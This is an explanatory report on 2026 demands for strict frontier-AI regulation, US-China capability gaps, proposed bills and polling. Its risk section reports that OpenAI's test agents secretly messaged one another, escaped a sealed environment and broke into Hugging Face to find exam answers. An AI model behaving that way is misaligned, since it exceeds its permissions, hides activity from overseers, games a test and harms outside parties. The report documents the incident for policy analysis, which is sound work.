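# Pressure for strict AI regulation, the case for global coordination, and distrust between rival states

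## Frontier AI, the two leading states and the choices in dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that build them. A single model can write software, answer a medical question or search a network for weaknesses without separate training for each task. The newest models also work as agents, operating a computer for long stretches to pursue a goal without a person directing each step. Many voters, researchers and legislators, and some company leaders, now want governments to limit this technology strictly. The most common reply is that a country that restricts its own developers lets a rival it cannot trust, usually China, get ahead.

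Some of the demands concern superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Nobody has yet built such a system. Since September 2026 the US administration has used "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so an American official who uses the phrase may mean an ordinary chatbot.

### Compute, and why the dispute is about two countries

Lawmakers who single out frontier models mostly do so by compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. South Korea's AI law, a Chinese standards framework and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress all set the threshold near 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations of training, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026).

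A threshold based on training compute soon becomes outdated. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K2 Thinking, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in November 2025, used about a fifth as much compute and scored much higher on Epoch's index of capabilities, 145 against 126. Better methods get more out of the same chips. At any given time, though, the developer with more chips has a large advantage, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute the last one took.

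American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad, according to figures in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December 2026 essay in the ChinaTalk newsletter. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States and has a large pool of engineers, but Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that neither makes up for its shortage of advanced chips and memory. That shortage is partly due to American export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and computing power.

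Every model at the top of Epoch's index since 2023 has come from the United States. China is the rival that American officials worry about, and Chinese scholars see the field in much the same way. Xiao (2026), a security scholar at Tsinghua University, refers to "the world's two leading AI powers" in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and most of them give away their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run.

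### How far apart the best models are

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets similar results. In May 2026, it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a gap of six months. The gap in hacking skill was only four months.

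Other reports put the gap near zero. Stanford University's AI Index called it "effectively closed" in April 2026, with the best American model 2.7% ahead (Business Today, 2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3% American lead on the LiveBench test, where Anthropic scored 83.4 and DeepSeek 81.1 (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026).

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. On an easy test, all the good models score near the top. GLM-5.2 got 98.6% on one of CAISI's high-school mathematics sets, slightly more than Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, which no developer could have trained on, it got 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI belongs to one of the two rival states, but Epoch, which does not, reached a similar figure. The estimates in months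 deserve more weight than the percentages.

These estimates of the American lead may be too low. Epoch dates models by public release, but American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that in late November 2026 the best American model scored 65 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and the best Chinese model scored 47, though a recent change in the firm's method had widened the gap somewhat. A lead of six to nine months is a fair estimate for general ability at the end of 2026.

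Particular skills can fall well outside that range, and averages hide occasional successes. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government testers had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

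China's position also depends on American work. Chinese labs train partly on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and they use published methods and cheaper second-hand training data. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted this way. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese labs did not draw on American work. That figure is rougher than the others because it relies on how capability has scaled with compute in the past and on scarce evidence about how much labs gain from distillation.

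### Three risks behind the demands

Loss of control means that an AI system takes harmful actions that its developers did not intend and cannot promptly stop. Concern about this has grown as AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that this process had made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research by 2028. In one experiment on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given a similar five to seven days improved it by 23%. IFP acknowledges that full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress.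 If it speeds up progress, models could improve faster than anyone can build the monitoring to contain them.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates the worry. OpenAI was testing unreleased models, with reduced safeguards, on a very hard hacking exam, using computers it had tried to seal off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the exam's answers. No human had directed them to. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported outside investigators' findings that about 1,200 agents used the message board and roughly 700 joined the attack. Nearly all the exam tasks they discussed came from a set no OpenAI model had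 ever solved. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, but carried on because they had misjudged how the exam was marked.

The episode did little damage and happened during a hacking test, with some safeguards off and tasks that were perhaps impossible, so it is poor evidence of how often AI products in ordinary use will behave like this. It is better evidence that a leading developer can misread its own models for weeks. An OpenAI team had seen some of the messages in late May, but the managers who handled a first security alert in early July did not know what the messages meant, and the company traced the break-in only on 20 July. IFP notes that Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less complex incidents. Amodei, who is arguing for a slowdown, fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the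 entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

People can use a working AI model to do harm. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026 leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. The other main concern is biology. IFP points to research in which current models designed working viral genomes and beat human virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Open weights make misuse harder to police, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Removing them was hardly necessary with GLM-5.2, which refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI had it develop software attacks.

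Economic disruption includes lost jobs, fewer chances to start a career, and wealth concentrated in a few companies. Amodei lists it beside the other two risks. IFP adds a more speculative version, in which a company keeps its best models for itself and gains power over everyone left with weaker ones. Much of the remedy lies in taxes, training and labour law, which a country can change without a rival's consent. Xiao thinks work and education may be the easiest subject for the two governments to discuss for this reason, or at least because it is less politically sensitive.

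### What governments could do, and how many of them

The mildest choice is transparency, which requires developers to disclose how they manage risks and report what goes wrong. California's SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, and New York's RAISE Act allows about 72 hours to file them, according to GCSP's summary. Mandatory testing goes further by requiring companies to check models for dangerous abilities before release. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a similar but voluntary framework, under which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release.

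Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. IFP criticizes the term as vague and proposes its own definition, in which government and industry would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety research or to putting existing AI to use. Under that scheme AI might still improve faster than it does today, which is not what many people understand by "pacing". ChinaTalk points out that delaying the release of finished models is a different policy, because capabilities keep growing inside the company.

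A pause, or halt, stops the development of more capable models for a set time or until developers meet certain conditions. A ban forbids a class of system, usually superintelligence, with no end date. One recent proposal for a blunter ban would stop AI data centres altogether. IFP objects that this would take computing power away from every other use of AI as well as from the dangerous research.

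How strict a rule is and how many countries it binds are separate questions, though people often argue as if the first settled the second. A 72-hour reporting deadline is a mild rule that California can set alone or forty governments can agree on. A cap on training compute is a strict rule, and it too can be national or international. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could probably impose a similar cap alone and stay ahead, while others would accept one only if China did the same. Unilateral restraint means limits that a country puts on its own developers whatever its rivals do. Coordination means any arrangement in which states adjust their AI policies to each other, from an emergency phone line to a binding treaty.

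The objection about China is mainly an objection to unilateral restraint. It has little force against a rule that requires a few days of paperwork from developers. If a strict rule also binds China, the objection becomes a doubt about whether China would comply.

### A short chronology

Amodei thinks that slowing AI development made little sense in 2023, when some people were already asking for it, because models were still too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones.

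- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- May 2023: Hundreds of researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first government talks on AI, in Geneva.
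- May 2026: Presidents Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to open a new government dialogue on AI.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. In the same month more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.
- September 2026: Amodei publishes a three-step plan for pacing, which starts with outside evaluators inside each company and ends with global coordination.

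## Who demands strict regulation and what they ask for

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter that makes the mildest of the prominent demands. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that governments could slow development later if they decided to, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

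IFP identifies three claims behind the request: that frontier companies are close to fully automating AI research, that automating it would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good way to address those risks. The letter doesn't justify any of them in detail. IFP looked for evidence itself and found the best support for the claim about automation. The length of software task that models can complete has doubled roughly every seven months. In a simple forecast by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, about four years later than company leaders expect. In August 2026 it was still unclear whether partial automation had made models improve faster. Anthropic's tests showed its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speedup.

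The claim about risk is harder to test. Automation could bring dangers years earlier and leave fewer people checking what the models do, but there is too little research to say how likely either is. Whether pacing is a good answer depends on what governments mean by it. Still, the request is easier to defend than the claims behind it, because if automation proves slow or harmless, the government will have paid for some monitoring tools it did not need. IFP applies the same reasoning in its recommendations, which include at least $84 million a year for CAISI, disclosure of how companies manage automated research, and protection for employees who report problems.

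### What Amodei proposed in June, September and November

Dario Amodei asked for stricter rules each time he wrote about the subject in 2026. In 2025, Anthropic had backed only transparency laws, because he thought nobody yet knew enough about the risks to write good rules against them. By June 2026, when he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had decided that transparency was no longer enough, mainly because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He wanted frontier models regulated much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Under his proposal, a qualified outside body would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release only over those dangers, with protections against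 political favouritism.

None of the proposals in the June essay would have slowed research inside a company. Amodei acknowledged that governments might one day have to treat AI more like nuclear material than like aircraft, but he advised against doing so before the evidence supported it.

By September, recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face break-in had persuaded Amodei that companies also needed to slow down. His plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Banks already work alongside government supervisors in this way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for its competitors. The rest of the plan depends on these evaluators because a company's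 promise to slow down means little unless outsiders can check it.

The next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei says that some of this is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The last step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they are willing and others can verify their compliance. He hopes to gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and to use it for alignment, which means making models pursue the goals their developers intend.

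The November essay turned to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. Companies assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They publish serious incidents.
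2. A government body, or an outside one that the government licenses, tests and audits models. If a model poses unacceptable risks, the authorities can stop the company from releasing it, using it internally or training it.
3. Independent evaluators get access close to that of an employee.
4. After training a much more capable model, a company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
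5. Models that reach a given level of capability have to meet matching standards of safety and security, and the authorities can halt training or deployment if they do not.

The main change since June is when the government can step in. Under the June proposal, it could act when a company wanted to release a model. The November principles would let it act earlier, during training and internal use. This matters because, months before releasing a model, a company can use it to build the next one. The June proposal treated automated research as a danger to test for, but by November Amodei wanted to limit how fast it could proceed.

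He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they have followed the rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, agrees on both points but doubts the principles would have much force. He argues that a company that wants to game a risk assessment probably can, and says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it actually uses. He also says embedded evaluators have so far had less access than employees do, because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

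The waiting period has drawn the sharpest criticism. Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI called it too short and said nothing in the proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A wait of 60 to 90 days would still let a company use each new model to build the next one four to six times a year, without limiting the size of each improvement. Capability standards might catch a very large jump, depending on how strictly an agency wrote them.

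Anthropic has begun to apply weaker versions of these rules to itself. It has postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is also testing a 14-day wait before a new model helps improve later ones, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants in law. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that safety work is exempt from the wait and that no security breach prompted the postponement.

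Amodei still opposes a pause. He calls it infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. The first reason would disappear if every country paused together, and thezvi asks him to say plainly whether he would then be in favour. He had partly answered that in February, when he said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

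### Pauses, bans and a moratorium

The stricter demands come mostly from outside the AI companies. In March 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced *S. 4214*, a U.S. Senate bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. According to Gizmodo, those laws would have to require government approval of AI systems before release, keep data centres from raising electricity prices or worsening climate change, prevent job losses, and share the economic gains.

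In September, Sanders called for an outright ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to do so. Later that month, he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

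The definition of superintelligence changed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, defined it as AI that could match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which arguably describes models already on sale. The sponsors' later statement, published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defined it as AI that exceeds people across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

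The pause would cover much more than the ban. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would apply to any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Until the department was fully staffed and had its rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. The threshold is a tenth of the one in South Korea's law. The head of the department could adjust it every year and would probably need to, since it would cover GPT-4 but not the far more capable Kimi K2 Thinking.

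Once the pause ended, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Today's models can already deceive people, so the ban's scope would depend heavily on how the department measured that ability. Individuals who recklessly broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and the sponsors want a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

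Sen. Bernie Sanders bases much of his case on the companies' own statements. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, his office cites past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and says that none of them took meaningful steps to honour those promises. Anthropic's postponement came almost three months after that statement. The bill differs most from Amodei's proposals on recursive self-improvement. Amodei would make a company wait before using a new model to build better ones, whereas Casar says the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of people.

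The two men also disagree about who should do the checking. Amodei would accept private testers that the government licenses and inspects. Casar rejects relying solely on auditors the companies pay, and wants a federal agency like the ones that oversee nuclear technology, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. He also wants a verifiable treaty with China alongside the domestic pause.

Some employees of AI companies prefer the ban to their employers' proposals. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes supporters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one of whom thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Other safety advocates have been more cautious. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors in Roll Call but called for "a more measured approach".

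The November midterm elections strengthened the demand. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original sponsors, called on the party to put a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda. Many voters also rejected data centres in local ballots. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* notes that opposition to data centres is largely about electricity bills and noise, so those results are weak evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence. The demand also comes from the right. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, has called for federal action.

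David Krueger, an AI researcher, goes further than any of these politicians and wants an indefinite moratorium that binds every country. The Sanders-Casar pause would apply in the United States and end once the new department was ready. A global moratorium would avoid the complaint that one country is restraining itself while others continue, but it would need the consent of governments that have so far agreed on very little.

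### Objections that have nothing to do with China

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that companies already have incentives to make their AI safe. He has a point, since a model that attacks other companies' computers is bad for business, and the leading developers do test their models before release. NTV reports that Amodei, citing aviation and medicine, answers that one unsafe company can put the public at risk even if most behave safely. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to prevent, also suggests that good incentives may not help much when a company does not understand what it has built.

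A slowdown also delays the benefits of AI. One person who replied to Ansari's post wrote that he had terminal lung cancer and that AI-assisted research might save him. Amodei feels this objection personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The strength of the objection depends on the rule. Under a 60-to-90-day wait, hospitals and laboratories could still use every model already available. The Sanders-Casar pause has no fixed length and would ban fine-tuning of covered models, which is one way researchers adapt general models to medical work.

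Many opponents also predict regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that regulating frontier labs would let the incumbents write the rules and keep out competitors, since they can afford the lawyers. Such rules exempt small companies. The exemption protects a business like Argil as long as it stays below the threshold, but it is less help to a newcomer that wants to train a frontier model. Le Pogam also complains that Amodei says far more about controlling AI than about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Amodei's June essay did suggest some limits on those officials, though only in outline.

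People who want stricter rules have their own version of the charge. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warn that companies could carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, likes much of the November essay but points to Anthropic's lobbying. He says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft of October 2026, which would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophe was imminent. That draft contradicts what Amodei asked for a month later. Anthropic has a better record in the states, where it helped pass several transparency laws. As a fair test, Bullock proposes that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

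Companies have less room to influence a ban than a system of audits. But the Sanders-Casar pause also ends with a new department writing detailed rules, and the same lobbyists would try to influence those.

Regulators may also know too little about the risks. Amodei raises this problem against his own side in his June essay, where he says that fixed lists of safety requirements tend to go wrong. Requirements that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while the largest risks are missing from the list. He says Anthropic has seen this happen repeatedly with its own voluntary policies. Westover and Sheffield see the same lack of knowledge as a reason to halt. They argue that a halt is safer because approving models one at a time cannot work if nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Amodei's approach works only if tests improve about as fast as the models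 do, and neither side has shown whether they will.

Dave Karpf, a political scientist, objects to companies setting their own pace at all. Amodei in effect answers him in the November essay, where he says that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone and asks Congress to take over. Karpf's objection stands until Congress does, and in January Anthropic will decide for itself whether its security is good enough to start training the next model.

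### Which demands had become law

As of December 2026, transparency is the only one of these demands that has become law in the United States. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws, and California's is already in force. The waiting periods and the embedded evaluators are voluntary. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 encourages companies to accept such evaluators, but a company could go back on its promise to host them without breaking the law.

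Federal testing before release is also voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Standard reports that Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models.

Several milder bills are pending alongside the ban. The oldest is a bipartisan bill from September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, it would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The bill's text on Congress.wiki mentions nationalization as a possible way to prevent or manage superintelligence.

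The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a system threatened catastrophic harm. This power is for emergencies and would not slow development in normal times. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, still a discussion draft in June, defines critical safety incidents and independent verification organizations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office.

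In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills. By early December, Congress had passed none of the bills described here. They lapse when its term ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democratic majorities should make hearings easier to get, but a new law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Trump telling the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

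## What voters choose when the question mentions China

President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain from it. When pollsters present Americans with that trade-off, most still choose caution. Most also want the United States to stay ahead of China, so each side can cite a poll that seems to settle the argument.

The polls differ mainly in what they ask people to give up. Two asked for no sacrifice. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* covers one, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers the other. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup poll that set safety against speed. Gallup ran it with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank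 concerned with American competitiveness. Fox News asked voters to weigh caution against staying ahead of China. Change Research, a polling firm with mostly Democratic clients, did the same in a poll reported in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). Fox News (2026) later asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act alone.

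| What people chose between | Poll | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | AP-NORC in the Los Angeles Times, September 2026 | US adults | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AI is advancing too quickly, at the right pace or too slowly | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly |
| Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | Vigers and Lall for Gallup, 2025 | US adults | 80% keep rules, 9% develop fast |
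| Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead to China, or looser rules | Swartz for Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | A majority for stricter rules |
| Coordinate with other countries or act independently | Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | 51% coordinate, 49% act independently |

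Mentioning China seems to reduce support for caution slightly. When Gallup asked without mentioning China, about 90% of the people who gave an opinion wanted to keep the rules. About 80% chose the careful approach when Fox's question mentioned China. The two questions also differ in other ways, so the ten-point gap is only a rough guide to the effect of mentioning China.

Democrats and Republicans are fairly close on safety. Gallup found 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans in favour of keeping the rules. The gap is wider on pace. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Republicans care more about American leadership in AI, which 54% of them and 34% of Democrats called extremely or very important in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

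The differences by age are harder to explain. In Fox's December poll, voters under 30 were more cautious than those over 65. In its May poll, which asked voters to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation, 66% of voters under 30 chose protection, compared with 88% of those over 65. One possible reason for the reversal is that young people care less about beating China. Only 26% of adults under 30 told Pew that American leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those 65 and over.

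### Wanting caution and the lead at once

CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults in September 2026. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted development to slow down (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). A March 2025 Change Research survey of 2,299 voters had similar results. Most preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive, but most also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Since both majorities came from the same sample, many people must hold both views.

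Some of the apparent contradiction comes from how researchers label the answers. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults that spring. Its 72% majority includes everyone who rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. RAND labelled a score of 10 "critical to U.S. national interest", and 37% chose it. Pew used words instead of numbers, and 43% said leadership was extremely or very important and 34% said somewhat important. If RAND had counted only scores of 9 and 10, its figure would have been about 45%. The two surveys probably measured much the same opinion, and "crucial" describes the view of a little under half the public.

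Fox's December question made caution easy to choose because a voter could reasonably think that careful development would also keep the country ahead of China. The Change Research question was a harder test because it gave the rules a drawback, and a majority still chose them. Swartz reports that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it on those terms. In the March 2025 survey, where the drawback was less competitive American companies, majorities in every party supported stricter rules. Naming China as the winner may have reduced Republican support, though the two surveys were a year apart.

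Support for an AI policy can depend more on the alternative offered than on the policy itself. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. The survey asked about federal oversight in eight different ways, and support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation. When asked about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 63% chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards.

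That result should worry supporters of the Sanders-Casar pause, which resembles the ban in the question. They could point to the 82% in the same poll who agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. That is close to the policy only 21% picked, but the threshold is higher, and people tend to agree with a statement when they have nothing to compare it with. A forced choice is a better guide to how voters would choose between two rival bills.

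Perhaps most people also give little thought to the race with China. AP-NORC asked adults how important various goals were for government policy on AI. About 8 in 10 put keeping AI under human control in the top two categories of importance, and about as many put protecting workers there. Slightly under half did so for competing with China, a little less than for promoting innovation. This helps explain why a person can support beating China in one question and caution in the next. It cannot explain the answers to the Fox and Change Research polls, because both mentioned China when they asked people to choose.

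The simplest explanation is that most Americans want AI to slow down without stopping. CBS found that very few wanted to stop it completely, partly because people hope for medical and scientific discoveries. A country with a lead of six to nine months can slow down and stay ahead, as long as it loses less time than its lead. With a longer slowdown, people would have to choose between the rules and the lead, and the Change Research result suggests that most would keep the rules.

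### Few voters think the United States is ahead

Few Americans think the United States is ahead of China in AI, so someone who favours racing would struggle to explain voters' caution by saying they assume a comfortable lead. When Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in late June 2026, for results it published in July, 36% said China was more advanced in AI and 12% said the United States was. Another 18% thought the two were about level, and 33% were not sure. More people also chose China than the United States among Republicans, by 30% to 17%, and among people who use chatbots.

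These numbers make it unlikely that caution depends on feeling safe. If Pew's figures hold for the voters Fox surveyed, people who think America is ahead make up at most 12 percentage points of the 80% who favor careful development, or 15% of that majority. Gallup also found that only 12% of Americans thought the country was moving ahead of others in AI, while 22% thought it was falling behind. In the same survey, just 15% were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025).

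Most of those who named China are mistaken about which country has the best models, and Americans have underrated their own country's AI for years. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a survey from around 2018 that asked each person to rate either Chinese or American AI research. Fifty-two per cent of those asked about China rated its research above average or the best in the world, compared with 46% of those asked about America.

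Pew's finding may have another explanation. Voters who believe that China already leads may think America has little left to lose from strict rules. To check this, a pollster would have to publish the answers on caution separately for people who think China is ahead and people who think America is. If the first group learned that America was ahead, they might become more protective of the lead, or they might decide that America could slow down and stay ahead.

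### What happens when pollsters stress the threat

Some time between late 2022 and mid-2024, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked Americans about AI policy before and after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After they considered the threat, support for limits fell to 50% and support for developing AI as fast as possible rose to 33%.

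This single prompt cut the lead for limits from 47 points to 17, which is a large shift. However, the project asked the same people twice, and some may have changed their answer because they guessed what the pollster wanted. The prompt also left out the other side's reply. Voters in a real campaign would hear both sides, so the true effect of the China argument may well be smaller.

Randomized experiments avoid the first problem by showing different messages to different people. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports one such experiment from the same early survey. Every participant read that an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read a short news article in which a security official argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and saw a quotation from either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking. Everyone then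 rated two statements, one supporting more spending on military AI and one supporting cooperation with China even if America had to give up some advantages.

People weakly agreed with both statements, and the article about staying ahead barely changed that. The Musk article reduced agreement with military spending by 27%. The Hawking article, which gave the same warning with an appeal to common humanity, had little effect, so it is hard to tell how much of the Musk result was due to the warning and how much to the messenger. The experiment is also old and was about weapons, which makes it weak evidence of how voters would react today to a limit on commercial AI. Together, the two studies suggest that mentioning China can shrink the majority for caution, but neither shows that majority disappearing.

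### Polls from groups with a stake in the answer

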